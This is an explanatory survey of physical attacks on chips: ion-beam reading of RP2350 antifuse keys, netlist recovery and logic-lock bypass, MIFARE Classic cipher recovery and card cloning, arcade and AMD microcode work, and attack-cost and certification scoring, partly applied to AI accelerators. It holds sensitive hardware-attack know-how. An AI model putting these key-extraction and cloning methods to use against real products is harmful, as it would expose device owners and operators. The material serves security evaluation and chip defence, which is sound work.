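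The known ways of reading antifuses gave some support to the vendors' claims that antifuses are secure. A transmission electron microscope can show a single rupture, but Zonenberg and colleagues estimate that preparing and imaging each bit would take about a day and several thousand dollars. Reading a 256-bit key this way would cost more than half a million dollars. Tiny needles could measure the electrical resistance of each cell, but only one cell at a time.

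IOActive used passive voltage contrast, a technique chip companies use to find faults. It makes differences in electrical charge visible across many cells at once. The analyst removes the wiring above the memory until only the tops of the contacts are left, then scans them with a weak beam of positively charged ions. The beam knocks electrons out of the surface and leaves positive charge behind. A detector collects the electrons to form a picture.

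On a written cell, that charge drains through the rupture, so the contact stays at a low voltage, the electrons reach the detector, and the contact looks bright. On an unwritten cell, the charge can't drain easily, so the contact becomes strongly positive, pulls the electrons back and looks dark. The difference was large enough for software to tell the ones from the zeros very reliably.

An electron microscope alone doesn't work on this memory, because its beam gives the gates a negative charge, which switches the transistors off and makes every contact look the same. Positive ions switch the transistors partly on. The team had expected written cells to look dark and worked out this explanation after seeing the opposite, so some of the details are still a hypothesis. The readings don't depend on the explanation, because they matched patterns the team had written to test chips beforehand.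 Electrons do work on some other memories, and Zonenberg and colleagues cite earlier work that read 350 nm flash directly with an SEM.

The simple form of the attack can't separate neighbouring rows because the cells come in pairs that share a contact. Each cell in a pair has its own gate wire, but the beam charges both wires, so the charge on the contact drains away if either cell has a rupture. If the two bits are a and b, the picture shows a OR b, so a bright contact could mean 01, 10 or 11.

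Whether this protects a key depends on what the other row contains. In each 64-word page of the memory, each of the first 32 words shares its contacts with the word 32 places later. In the usual mode a word holds 16 bits of data, so a 256-bit key takes up 16 words. The chip sets access permissions one page at a time, so Zonenberg and colleagues expect many products to keep a single key in a page and leave the rest blank. The other row would then be all zeros, and the picture would show the key exactly.

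If the other row holds random data that the attacker already knows, each 0 in it reveals a bit of the key and each 1 hides one, so about half of the key stays unknown. That leaves about 2⁶⁴ possibilities for a 128-bit key, which a rich attacker might be able to search, and about 2¹²⁸ for a 256-bit key, which is too many for anyone to search. IOActive says that even a partial reading can narrow the search enough to guess the rest, but this is true only in the more favourable cases.

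The team suggested two ways to separate the rows. One is to scan an area so small that only one of the two gate wires becomes charged. The other is to use the ion beam instrument to lay down a metal strip connecting one of the wires to ground. Comparing the brightness of the contacts might also show whether one cell or both had ruptured, but attempts at this had failed by the time the paper came out.

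Preparing the attack took longer than reading the memory. IOActive estimates that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks to study the memory and develop the process on blank chips. Working out which cell holds which bit took about three days and two test chips. Each target chip then takes a day or two, and copying the entire memory might take another day. Once the chip was ready, the team read one of the memory's 24 sections, or 4,096 bits, in about an hour.

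The attack destroys the chip and can also destroy the data. In one early experiment, the team used a beam of argon ions to remove material and got an excellent surface, but every antifuse in the array had turned into a 1. IOActive advises that a real attacker would probably obtain several chips in case one broke. Spare chips help only if they all hold the same secret. An attacker who wants a per-device key has only one chip to work on, and a mistake while polishing it permanently destroys the key.

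A hired lab produced this result, and nothing in it suggests that a home lab could repeat it without an ion beam, though ion beams can be rented by the hour. The lab's target was a test value. In real products, the RP2350's antifuses can hold either kind of secret. If a company encrypts the same program with the same key for every unit, that key is a shared secret, and an attacker can expose it by destroying one chip. The antifuses also hold a fingerprint of the public key used to check new software, and that fingerprint doesn't need to be secret.

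As a defence, Raspberry Pi suggests writing every bit twice, once as it is and once inverted, in the two cells of a pair. Each pair then contains exactly one 1, so every contact looks bright and the simple picture reveals nothing. This needs no change to the chip, but it halves the space available. Since an attacker may yet learn to tell the two cells apart, the company also recommends storing a much larger block of random data in this form and calculating the key from all of it with a hash function. An attacker working through the pairs one by one would then have far more to read, and a single mistake would produce a completely different key.

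The company said in January 2025 that a later version of the chip would probably fix the weaknesses that Cullen and Courdesses had used, and that settings could already block Muench's attack. It admitted that it had overestimated its defences against power glitches and the cost and complexity of laser attacks. Its only response to the ion beam attack was the advice on how to store keys.

Other products probably have the same problem. In *Extracting Antifuse Secrets from the DEF CON 32 badge (RP2350)*, Zonenberg (2025) considered it highly likely that every product using this family of Synopsys memory at 40 nm was vulnerable. He had not yet tested other companies' antifuses or other process nodes. When Zonenberg and colleagues presented the work at a USENIX security conference in August 2025, the method still recovered only the combined rows.

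They advise chip designers to assume that an attacker can read any memory, and to avoid storing valuable long-lived secrets where possible, for instance by giving each device its own key. If a secret has to stay on the chip, they suggest encrypting it with a circuit made of ordinary logic gates. Memories are easy to spot on a die because of their regular structure, but to undo the encryption, an attacker would first have to find that circuit among millions of similar-looking gates and work out what it does.

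## Rebuilding a secret circuit from images

To recover an algorithm built from ordinary logic gates, an attacker has to rebuild its netlist from photographs and then work out what the gates do together. Amateurs have done this for whole processors from the 1970s and 1980s. With later chips, people have usually targeted only one small part.

### From layers to gates

According to Karadağ and colleagues, a careful project often begins by sacrificing one chip, which the analyst cuts across all its layers to learn each layer's thickness and composition. These determine how to remove the layer. The analyst then delayers and photographs a second chip, and software stitches the pictures of each layer together.

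Next, the analyst has to line up the images of the layers. A wire on one layer connects to the layer below through a via, a small plug of metal. If the two images are misaligned by about the width of a wire, the via seems to join the wrong wires. Software finds points that neighbouring layers share and stretches one image to fit the other.

Fyrbiak and colleagues explain that an analyst has to identify each type of gate by hand only once, after which software can find the other copies. This works because designers assemble digital circuits from a library of ready-made gates, called standard cells, and every copy of a cell has the same layout.

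The wires are harder to trace. Simple software separates metal from insulation by brightness, and better software also checks the result against limits on how thin or close together the wires can be, so it can reject impossible ones. Researchers have turned to machine learning, but a model trained on one chip often does badly on another because shapes, materials and polishing all vary. A speck of dust can hide a via, and uneven polishing can wear away part of a layer. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that a perfect netlist requires several copies of the chip, and that people will have to keep correcting the software's output by hand.

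### From gates to an algorithm

The recovered netlist is very hard to read because it lacks the designers' signal names and doesn't show how they divided the circuit into modules, as Wallat, Albartus and colleagues (2019) point out in *Highway to HAL*. They released HAL, a free program that shows the netlist as a graph and lets analysts write their own searches.

Those searches rely on common patterns in chip design. The bits of a register usually share a control signal, so memory cells that load at the same moment probably belong to the same register. Gates in the same module tend to be close together and to have more connections with each other than with the rest of the chip. Once an analyst has a plausible group, software can compare it with known circuits such as adders and counters, and a logic solver can check whether the match is exact.

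Control logic, which decides what the chip does next, can be identified by loops in its wiring, because its next state depends on its current one. Standard graph algorithms find these loops quickly. Wallat and colleagues used this to attack a published locking scheme called HARPOON, which adds extra states before the chip's normal ones so that the chip works properly only after someone enters a secret sequence of inputs. With the netlist loaded in HAL, the team could map the states and read the sequence off the map. They could also bypass the lock by changing the circuit's starting state.

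The second attack is easy on an FPGA, a chip that loads its circuit from a file, because the attacker can edit the file. On an ordinary chip, the attacker would have to physically alter the die. The first attack needs only the netlist, and if every unit has the same lock, the attacker can use one netlist to unlock all of them.

Published methods are much less reliable on real chips than these examples suggest. Almost all of them assume an error-free netlist, according to Karadağ and colleagues, and photographs rarely produce one. In the final step, experts still have to work out by hand what the recovered algorithm is for.

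### The MIFARE Classic

The MIFARE Classic is a contactless card used to open doors and pay fares, for example as London's Oyster card. Its manufacturer, NXP (formerly part of Philips), had sold more than a billion and kept the encryption algorithm secret for 14 years. No software version of the algorithm was known to exist, so nobody could recover it by reverse-engineering a program.

*Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*, by Karsten Nohl, David Evans, Starbug and Henryk Plötz, describes how they recovered the secret circuit from the silicon. Nohl and Evans were at the University of Virginia, while Starbug and Plötz belonged to the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association.

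The team dissolved the plastic cards in acetone, which took about half an hour and left chips of roughly one square millimetre. They removed the chips' layers with polishing emulsion or very fine sandpaper. In *Secret Algorithms in Hardware*, Nohl (2008) told a security conference that this could be done "on your kitchen table" and that buying blank chips would make extraction unnecessary.

Tilt was the main difficulty. The layers are so thin that polishing a slightly tilted chip removes part of one layer while part of the layer above remains. Setting the chip in a block of plastic reduced the tilt but didn't eliminate it, so the team polished and photographed the chip several times and had their software assemble each layer from whichever pictures showed it. They used an ordinary optical microscope at 500× magnification and Hugin, the free panorama program that Goodspeed used for the Game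 Boy.

The chip had six layers and several thousand gates, but only about 70 types of gate. The team marked an example of each type, and their software searched the image for other copies, including rotated and mirrored ones. It looked for the largest gates first, because some large gates contain smaller ones. Searching the whole chip took less than ten minutes.

The team didn't try to rebuild the chip's whole circuit. Slides from the 2007 Chaos Communication Congress, where the work first appeared, say that even this tiny chip was too large to analyse entirely, although the later paper says it would certainly have been possible. The team knew that the card used a 48-bit key, so the cipher had to contain a register of at least 48 bits and a number of XOR gates, which output 1 when their inputs differ. They found both in one corner of the chip. A circuit beside them had an output but no input,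 and looked like a random number generator.

The team then traced the connections in those two parts by hand and made a fair number of mistakes. They found some through redundant checks and others through statistics, because parts of a sensible cipher should produce ones and zeros about equally often, and a wrongly connected part may not. Scripts written afterwards got over 95 per cent of the metal connections right in early tests, and the team could easily spot the errors by laying the result over the photograph.

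The pictures showed the cipher's structure but not what went into it or when, because that depended on control logic the team had not analysed. To find out, they used a reader whose timing they could control, changed bits of the key and of the card's identification number together, and noted which combinations the card still accepted. The pattern showed the order in which the two numbers entered the register.

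The complete cipher, Crypto-1, is very simple. At each clock tick, the 48 bits in the register shift one place, and the XOR of 18 of them fills the empty place. A function of 20 fixed positions in the register then produces one bit of keystream, the sequence that encrypts the message. The cipher takes about 400 gates, compared with 3,400 for the smallest version of the standard cipher, AES, known to the team.

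Knowing the cipher didn't give the team anyone's key, since the keys sit in the card's flash memory and can differ from card to card. But now they could look for weaknesses:

- A 48-bit key has 2⁴⁸ (about 281 trillion) possible values. From a trial version of the cipher, the team estimated that 64 FPGAs could try them all in under 50 minutes.
- The card's random numbers had only 16 bits and depended entirely on how long the card had been switched on. By controlling the timing, the team got the same "random" number every time.
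- The key and the identification number entered the register without any scrambling, so a table of keys calculated for one card could serve for all of them.

Together, the last two weaknesses allow an attacker to do most of the computation in advance. A complete lookup table would fill 1,500 terabytes, but a compressed version, called a rainbow table, could fit into a few terabytes and reveal a card's key within minutes. The attacker would read the card's number, impersonate the card to a real reader, record two replies, look up the key and copy the card. Nohl and colleagues thought the attack could be profitable even if used only to copy bus tickets.

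By January 2008 the Dutch government was reconsidering its plan to use the cards for a national ticketing system, according to the UVA Security Research Group's *Mifare Cipher Exposed* (2008). Cities that had already issued the cards were in a worse position, because nobody can update a cipher built from logic gates. They could give each card its own keys, watch for suspicious journeys, or switch to cards that used an established cipher and cost at least twice as much.

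A group at Radboud University in the Netherlands soon worked out the same cipher from the messages between cards and readers, without opening a chip. The two results weren't fully independent, since the university's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* credits the Congress talk with contributing to its researchers' understanding. Even so, people may be able to work out a secret algorithm from its behaviour as well as from the chip's layout.

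The MIFARE work used equipment within reach of a home lab, though half the team came from a university. The case was also unusually favourable because the target was small and very regular, the chip had no protection against this kind of analysis, and the cipher was so weak that publishing it nearly broke it. If the chip had used AES with a long key and good random numbers, the same photographs would have revealed only an algorithm that is already public.

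### Old processors and arcade boards

Amateurs have reconstructed the entire circuits of some simple chips. For Visual6502, Greg James, Barry Silverman and Brian Silverman photographed the 6502, a processor from 1975, and traced the shapes on the die. From these they made a simulation, which runs in a web browser, of the chip's roughly 3,500 transistors. The same project made the ARM1 simulation that Shirriff used to explain how that processor works. Shirriff usually traces circuits himself, one functional part at a time, on chips whose transistors are clearly visible under an ordinary microscope.

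Eduardo Cruz had a more practical aim. In 1993 the Japanese company Capcom introduced an arcade system called CPS2, whose games kept their encryption keys in battery-powered memory. The system resisted piracy for most of its commercial life, but when a board's battery ran out, the game stopped working for good unless collectors modified the board.

On his blog, ArcadeHacker (2018), Cruz describes opening all 11 of the system's custom chips. Capcom had connected the battery to every custom chip on the game board, including those that had no use for it, which Cruz interprets as a deliberate attempt to obscure which ones needed it. A six-pin connector on later boards gave him a better clue. No game used it, and people who experimented with it had found that it made the game stop working for no apparent reason.

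Three of the pins led only to a chip labelled DL-1827. Cruz examined that chip's logic and found that it only passed the signals on to the neighbouring DL-1525. On the DL-1525's die, which is about 7 mm across, he found 158 one-bit memory cells connected in a chain. They held the keys and some settings, and he checked his reading of the cells in a simulator.

Cruz could stop there because the circuit showed where a game's keys went and how to load them again. It couldn't tell him the keys themselves, which are lost when the battery dies. ArcadeHacker's *Capcom CPS2 Security Programming Guide* gives collectors a way to revive dead boards without modifying them, and says the work took a small group of enthusiasts almost two years. Some of the 158 bits still had no known purpose when Cruz wrote up the work, so people can defeat a circuit without fully understanding it.

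Capcom's decoy chip delayed the group but didn't stop them. The chips were old enough that their features measured 0.7 to 0.8 micrometres, which visible light can easily resolve. Cruz could also practise on unused DL-1525s that a Chinese reseller was still offering online.

Loïc Petit attempted a fuller reconstruction, and in November 2020 he published complete schematics for another Capcom chip, the CPS-B-21, which handles graphics and some security functions. RetroRGB, a site about old games consoles, reports that this one chip took seven months and hundreds of hours, with help from many people, including McMaster and Cruz.

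### How a university handled a bigger chip

Koppe, Kollenda and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode*, studied a much larger chip, AMD's 130 nm Sempron 3100+. They wanted to understand its microcode, the internal program that breaks complicated instructions into simple steps. They got a good idea of where to look from a die photograph someone else had published.

They drilled off the heat sink, freed the die with nitric acid and removed its layers by polishing and plasma etching. They needed only one area of the die, so polishing errors elsewhere didn't matter. The memory appeared at the seventh layer, and its details were too fine for an optical microscope, so they used a scanning electron microscope (SEM). They found three 30 KB blocks of ROM and read the bits with Laurie's program, Rompar.

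This work read a ROM, so it is weaker evidence about circuits than the MIFARE work. The team estimated that covering the whole processor would have taken more controlled delayering and several months just to photograph and process the layout. They learned most of what they knew about the microcode without looking inside the chip, by sending the processor altered microcode updates and recording what changed or crashed. This was possible because AMD's processors of that generation accepted updates without checking a signature. The team could eventually write microcode of their own, including a hidden backdoor that a web page could trigger.

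Nohl's team had also combined pictures of one small area with experiments on a working chip. This takes less work than recovering a complete netlist, and a sensible attacker would probably try it first. It worked on AMD's chips partly because they didn't check for a signature on updates. AMD introduced strong protection for the updates in 2011.

### What 187 papers can and can't show

In the survey by Karadağ and colleagues, only four of the 40 chip-level papers with a known process node reach 22 nm or below. Another 39 papers didn't disclose the node, and some of them may have studied chips at 22 nm or below, so the true count may be higher than four.

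The survey also tested whether other people could use the published results. Of the 187 papers, 31 had released software, images or other material, in 30 packages because two papers shared one. The reviewers could reproduce key results with only seven of the packages.

The reviewers did not find any of the other 23 results to be wrong. Five packages were no longer accessible, and some of the rest had no results to test. All 20 tools they could obtain ran, though most needed some repair. Attempts to reproduce results failed mainly because the original images, netlists or scoring programs were missing. Legal concerns partly explain these gaps, since chip images may contain someone's intellectual property and EU export rules may cover the software. An attacker therefore can't download a finished tool that turns photographs of a modern chip into a netlist, but could still build one from the published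 methods.

The survey's data can't show whether the field lacks a broad hobbyist community, as the survey claims, because Karadağ and colleagues counted only peer-reviewed papers in English. They left out technical reports and dissertations, let alone blogs, so their sample would not have included Cruz's or Petit's work. Academics do read such work, though. Koppe and colleagues cite Shirriff's analysis of the ARM1 in their discussion of microcode.

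The claim still seems roughly right if the emphasis is on "broad". Far fewer people recover circuits than photograph dies or read ROMs, and the same names keep turning up in each other's acknowledgements. Volunteers can divide the reading of a ROM by tile and use a checksum to confirm when they have finished. A netlist takes months of work before it is useful, and the reward is usually a working arcade board. An attacker with a commercial motive could pay people to do that work, so the shortage of hobbyists limits what gets published more than what someone could do.

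### A whole accelerator or one small block

Suppose someone photographs an 814 mm² die, about the size of Nvidia's H100, with an SEM, and each picture covers a square 20 micrometres on a side at 5 nm per pixel. Each picture then has 16 million pixels. If each pixel takes a microsecond and moving the stage takes one second, each picture takes 17 seconds.

The number of pictures per layer is the area of the die divided by the area of one picture:

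814,000,000 µm² / 400 µm² ≈ 2,035,000

At 17 seconds each, the pictures would take about 400 days. A 0.1 mm² security block needs only 250 pictures per layer, which would take about 70 minutes.

Both figures assume that the pictures fit together edge to edge. With the 30 per cent overlap that Shirriff recommends for optical pictures, each one adds a square 14 micrometres across, and the number of pictures roughly doubles. The last row below also multiplies the time by twelve, the largest number of layers that Koppe and colleagues mention for processors like theirs.

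| | Whole die, 814 mm² | One block, 0.1 mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures per layer, no overlap | 2,035,000 | 250 |
| Time per layer, no overlap | 400 days | 71 minutes |
| Time per layer, 30% overlap | 2.2 years | 2.4 hours |
| Twelve layers, 30% overlap | 27 years | 29 hours |

A rich attacker could divide the large job among many chips and microscopes, so the 27-year figure is a better guide to cost than to delay. The small job would take no more than a long weekend on one rented microscope.

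The table leaves out most of the work. Someone has to remove each layer of a 4 nm chip cleanly, and no published netlist project has worked on a chip close to that node. A small target helps here too, because a 0.1 mm² area only has to stay flat over about a third of a millimetre, compared with nearly 30 mm for the whole die. Each failed attempt uses up another chip. The analysis may well take longer than everything else. At the average density of the RTX 3090, an older and less dense chip, 0.1 mm² holds about 4.5 million transistors, enough for over a million simple gates, compared with several thousand on the MIFARE chip.

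A secret circuit could also be much smaller than 0.1 mm². At four transistors per gate, the 3,400-gate version of AES would need about 13,600 transistors, which would fit into a single SEM picture at the same density. The hard part would be knowing which of the two million pictures to take. Nohl's team looked for a register of known length, and Cruz followed the wires from a connector. On an accelerator, an attacker might trace the wires leading out of the memory that holds the key. Designers can make that search harder by scattering the circuit among unrelated logic. A large die makes the whole chip harder to image, but it doesn't protect a small circuit that an attacker can locate.

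## What the work costs, how its difficulty is graded, and where the floor lies

Most of the home-lab results came from equipment that cost between a few hundred and about ten thousand dollars. Some of the hired-lab results needed instruments worth several hundred thousand dollars, but people can rent those by the hour. Cost alone therefore stops few attackers. Engineers' schemes for grading attacks also include the time, skill and number of chips required.

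### Buying the equipment

Opening a chip was already cheap thirty years ago. *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) describes exposing a smartcard's die with $30 worth of tools from a pharmacy and acid that was easy to find in any chemistry laboratory. The chip still worked afterwards.

Disturbing a running chip has become cheap more recently. *Security Highlight*, a review of the RP2350 contest by the test-equipment maker Keysight, puts the equipment for Cullen's power glitch at well under $1,000 and Courdesses's home-built laser rig at less than €1,000. These prices cover only the parts, and a buyer would still have to find the right spot on the die and the right moment to fire.

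Infrared imaging can be cheap too. NetSPI's staff look through the back of a chip with a Raspberry Pi camera, which detects infrared light well beyond its advertised range. They light the die from the side with an LED.

Electron microscopes cost much more. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes a guide for laboratories that test chips, *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), which sorts equipment by purchase price, new or refurbished. It puts a low-end scanning electron microscope (SEM) between €10,000 and €200,000 and a high-end one above that.

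| Equipment | Price | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for opening a smartcard chip | $30 in 1996 | Anderson and Kuhn |
| Infrared inspection camera | About $180 | Huang |
| 1 W infrared laser | $200 | Quasi Scientist |
| Power-glitching equipment | Well under $1,000 | Keysight |
| Home-built laser fault rig | Under €1,000 | Keysight |
| Basic microscope for dies | $1,600 | Svarichevsky |
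| 20 W fibre-laser engraver | From $2,999 | xTool |
| Microscope with camera and moving stage | About $10,000 | Gerlinsky |
| Low-end SEM or FIB | €10,000 to €200,000 | ENISA |
| High-end SEM or FIB | Over €200,000 | ENISA |

ENISA's price bands overstate the cost of a home lab. They put both optical microscopes and wet-chemistry equipment, which presumably includes a fume hood, at €10,000 to €200,000. A testing laboratory may pay that much, but hobbyists buy old microscopes and replace the parts, and some don't need a fume hood because they grind packages open instead of using acid.

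### Renting an ion beam

Anderson and Kuhn put the price of a FIB at several million dollars in 1996. IOActive now puts it at several hundred thousand, plus tens of thousands a year to keep it running. Few attackers would need to buy one, since they can rent time on one by the hour. IOActive cites the University of Washington, which charges $200 an hour for the machine and $165 for a member of staff. Keysight estimates $400 to $600 an hour for a machine with a qualified operator.

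From these rates it is possible to estimate what the RP2350 attack would cost someone who owned no ion beam. Suppose the attacker paid $365 for every hour of the project, including the hours spent on other equipment:

- One target chip takes one or two working days, or 8 to 16 hours. That costs about $2,900 to $5,800.
- Developing the method on practice chips takes one or two weeks, or 40 to 80 hours. That costs about $14,600 to $29,200.

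The total is roughly $17,500 to $35,000. The ion beam should actually cost much less than estimated, because polishing a chip takes longer than scanning it. But the estimate leaves out the polishing equipment and the attacker's wages. A company could easily afford this, and so could some individuals. Each additional chip costs much less than the first, which matters to anyone who wants to extract keys from many chips.

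An attacker also needs someone who can operate the machine. ENISA says that using such tools efficiently takes either very long experience or an operator hired along with the equipment. An operator may ask where the sample came from, which would be a bigger problem for a smuggler than for a contest entrant. But an attacker has many laboratories to try. In 1996, Anderson and Kuhn counted several hundred professionally equipped semiconductor laboratories worldwide, and students had already used some of them for amateur attacks.

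### How the next person pays less

People who open chips share much of what they need. CAPS0ff raised money through crowdfunding and then monthly donations, and owners of arcade boards sent it chips. Its work on the C-Chip began with an X-ray that someone else had taken, which showed what was inside the package before the group risked using acid. In late 2017 the group expected to get access to a machine for attaching bond wires, which would have replaced some delicate handwork.

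Software and instructions cost nothing to copy. Goodspeed's MaskRomTool and the netlist program HAL are free, and anyone can buy Goodspeed's book. Amateurs were already sharing methods in the 1990s, when several undergraduates told a mailing list for smartcard hackers that they had opened chips with nitric acid.

The RP2350 contest produced the most complete package, a collection of proofs of concept for five attacks on the Raspberry Pi chip. The researchers published it together, and anyone can download it with one command. Cullen and Courdesses worked independently, Muench was at the University of Birmingham, and the others came from IOActive and Hextree, the security firm that helped run the contest. Hextree found its attack while testing the chip for Raspberry Pi. The attack used two precisely timed electromagnetic pulses to stop the chip from locking its antifuse memory.

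Some attacks can be sold as products. Keysight warns that someone could build the power-glitch attacks on the RP2350 into a modchip, a small add-on circuit that disturbs the processor at the right moment. Modchips typically cost less than $100, and the buyer doesn't need to understand how they work.

An ion beam attack is harder to pass on like this. A written procedure saves the next attacker the weeks of development, but someone still has to polish the chip and operate the instrument. ENISA rates ion beam work as requiring an expert even when the attack is simple and well described.

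### Grading the attacker

In 1991 engineers at IBM divided attackers into three classes, which Anderson and Kuhn reproduce:

- **Class I, clever outsiders**, are often very intelligent but may not know the system well. They have moderately sophisticated equipment and usually look for an existing weakness instead of creating one.
- **Class II, knowledgeable insiders**, have specialised training, possible access to most of the system, and often highly sophisticated instruments.
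- **Class III, funded organisations**, can assemble teams of specialists and give them plenty of money and the most advanced tools. They may recruit people from Class II.

Anderson and Kuhn found that these classes didn't sort people and equipment very well. Amateur pay-television hackers and students had used acid and glitches successfully, and some got into professional laboratories through student projects. They also understood that some pirates used ion-beam equipment, which low-budget attackers could rent. Their 1997 follow-up paper described attacks for people who couldn't afford a semiconductor laboratory.

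IOActive's team doesn't fit the classes either. It had specialists and an ion beam, like a funded organisation, but little money for the project.

Anderson and Kuhn thought the critical question was whether the attacker could get unsupervised access to the device. Banks used security modules that a dishonest service engineer could have defeated in two visits, by disabling the tamper protection on the first and taking the keys on the second. The banks weren't worried, because they kept the modules under observation and controlled the visits. A pay-television company can't do that with a card in a customer's living room.

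RAND, an American research institute, proposed a newer scale in 2024, in a report on protecting AI models from theft. Its five levels of operational capacity are roughly as follows:

| Level | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur | One | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2. Opportunistic professional | One | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3. Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten | Several months | Up to $1 million |
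| 4. Standard operation by a leading state agency | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5. Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

By the rental estimate above, the RP2350 attack costs too much for level 2 but far less than the limit for level 3. CAPS0ff is harder to place because one person can own its equipment, but its volunteers have spent months or years on some chips. Time and money rise together on RAND's scale, but hobbyists often have plenty of time and very little money, so a designer who protects a chip only against level 2 could underestimate them.

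### Grading the attack

The smartcard industry grades attacks rather than attackers. Its current method comes from the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), which draws on experience from certifying real products. ENISA adapted it for the EU, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) put version 2 on the list of documents that apply to European certifications. In May 2026, the industry association GlobalPlatform (2026) was still presenting the same thresholds to its members.

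An evaluator scores each attack twice, once for identification (finding the attack and showing that it works) and once for exploitation (repeating it on another chip, usually with written instructions from the first attacker). More points mean a harder attack.

| Factor | Points for identification / exploitation |
|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour 0/0; under a day 1/3; under a week 2/4; under a month 3/6; over a month 5/8; over four months 6/10 |
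| Expertise | Layman 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; experts in several fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the chip | Public 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 4/3; critical 6/5; known to only a few individuals 9/impractical |
| Chips needed | Under 10 0/0; under 30 1/2; under 100 2/4; over 100 3/6 |
| Equipment | None 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; several bespoke types 7/8 |
| Special test samples | Public or not needed 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 (identification only) |

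As a guide, standard equipment costs up to €10,000, specialised equipment up to €200,000, and bespoke equipment more. Special samples are chips with protections turned off or with secrets the evaluator already knows. ENISA allows the four-month level only when measurements support an estimate that the attack would take that long.

The evaluator adds the two columns together:

| Total points | Attackers the product can resist |
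|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | No rating |
| 16 to 20 | Basic |
| 21 to 24 | Enhanced-Basic |
| 25 to 30 | Moderate |
| 31 or more | High |

If the easiest attack on a chip scores 27, for example, the chip resists attackers of moderate potential but not high.

An attack loses many of these points when every chip holds the same secret. If the first attacker recovers the shared master key, the instructions for the second attacker can include it. ENISA therefore awards no exploitation points in this case, and gives the example of a master key read out of ROM.

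This limits how high a shared secret can score. An attack that needs only public information and no special samples can score at most 23 points for identification, with 6 for time, 7 for expertise, 3 for chips and 7 for equipment. That total is graded Enhanced-Basic, so a manufacturer can't reach the top grade just by making the work slow and expensive.

The package can add a few points if the manufacturer claims it as part of the chip's security. In ENISA's worked example, a simple laser attack on the same chip scores 18 when the die is bare or easy to expose, 21 when another package sits on top, and 24 when a second chip is glued on and the first can't run without it. Many AI accelerators combine several dies in one package, so some might get those six extra points. An ordinary flip-chip gets none if the attacker can work from its exposed back.

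ENISA can also class an attack as impractical, which automatically counts as High. One way this can happen is if the attack uses up too many chips. If the manufacturer makes n chips, the limit for identification is the smaller of 2,000 and

n / (1 + (log₁₀ n)²)

For 20,000 chips, that is 1,025. A product made in the hundreds of thousands would reach the cap of 2,000, so an attacker could ruin many accelerators before the attack counted as impractical for this reason. The cost of buying them would probably stop most people much sooner.

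### Three attacks scored

The scores below are estimates based on the published accounts and ENISA's table, and no certification body has issued them. Each cell gives identification points first and exploitation points second, with a range where the facts are uncertain.

| Factor | Mask ROM read at home | Pay-television chip | RP2350 antifuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2–5 / 0 | 5–6 / 3–6 | 3–5 / 4 |
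| Expertise | 2–5 / 0 | 5–7 / 2–4 | 5 / 4 |
| Knowledge of the chip | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Chips needed | 0 / 0 | 0–1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Equipment | 1–3 / 0 | 1–3 / 2 | 3–5 / 4–6 |
| Special test samples | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtotals | 5–13 / 0 | 11–17 / 7–12 | 11–15 / 12–14 |
| **Total for a shared secret** | **5–13** | **11–17** | **11–15** |
| **Total for a per-device key** | **Not applicable** | **18–29** | **23–29** |

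The mask ROM gets no rating under any of these assumptions. A small, clean ROM might take a practised person less than a week, while CAPS0ff's Sega processors took many months. The equipment could count as standard based on its price, or as specialised according to ENISA's list. Even if the work took more than four months, the score would rise only to 14, because every chip contains the same bits.

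Time is the biggest uncertainty for the pay-television chip. Gerlinsky had to read a ROM, develop a glitch and rewrite much of the chip's software, so the estimated time is more than a month. Someone repeating the attack on a second box wouldn't need to photograph the ROM again and could use standard equipment, so the estimate for that ranges from a few hours to several weeks.

The grade also depends on how the television company manages its keys. ENISA gives two examples close to this case. An attack that takes a week is impractical if each card has its own key and the company cancels it within days, but an attack can be worthwhile even if it takes a year when the system relies on a common key that stays valid. Gerlinsky's attack could therefore score as low as 11 against a company that never changes its category key, and automatically count as High against one that finds and cuts off the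 stolen box quickly enough.

For the RP2350, the lower equipment score covers a low-end FIB, or an evaluator who gives fewer points because attackers can rent the machine. IOActive says a single-beam instrument is enough, so the estimate doesn't count an SEM as a second bespoke tool. The longer time includes the work of inventing the method. The practice chips add no points because anyone can buy one and write known data to it. All the scores assume that the neighbouring row of memory is blank, because otherwise the published method can't recover the exact key.

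If every product holds the same antifuse key, the total is only 11 to 15, which means no rating. Yet ENISA also says that an attack needing bespoke equipment should rate at least Moderate, which starts at 25. The two rules conflict here, and a certification body would have to choose between them. The shared-secret rule is more useful to a designer, because using an ion beam once can expose every product.

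A chip's easiest attack sets its grade, so none of these figures is a grade for the RP2350 as a whole. Suppose Cullen's power glitch took an expert more than a month to develop, and someone proficient could then repeat it in under a day, with standard equipment both times. The attack would score 5 + 5 + 1 for identification and 3 + 2 + 2 for exploitation, a total of 18. The chip would resist only Basic attackers, however hard its antifuses were to read.

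### What the public record leaves out

Some successful attackers have good reason to keep their methods secret. The pay-television pirates who reportedly used ion beams were selling the results, and publishing their methods would have helped their rivals and the broadcasters. ENISA admits that its scoring assumes the first attacker shares everything with later ones, which competing criminals may not do.

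Public work on the Clipper chip may have lagged behind private work by at least 13 years. Anderson and Kuhn wrote in 1996 that, according to a reliable source, at least one American chipmaker had reverse-engineered the chip shortly after its launch. Goodspeed's photograph of the die came out in 2009. The 1996 account is hearsay, and a chipmaker has better instruments than a hobbyist.

Lack of interest also keeps chips out of the record. CAPS0ff dropped Sega's gate arrays because they held no program, though it said it might return to them if recovering the circuits became feasible.

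The published record probably makes the work look quicker and more reliable than it is, because most people who ruin a chip have little reason to write about it. CAPS0ff is unusual in having published an account, with program code, of its failed attempt to use the C-Chip's test mode.

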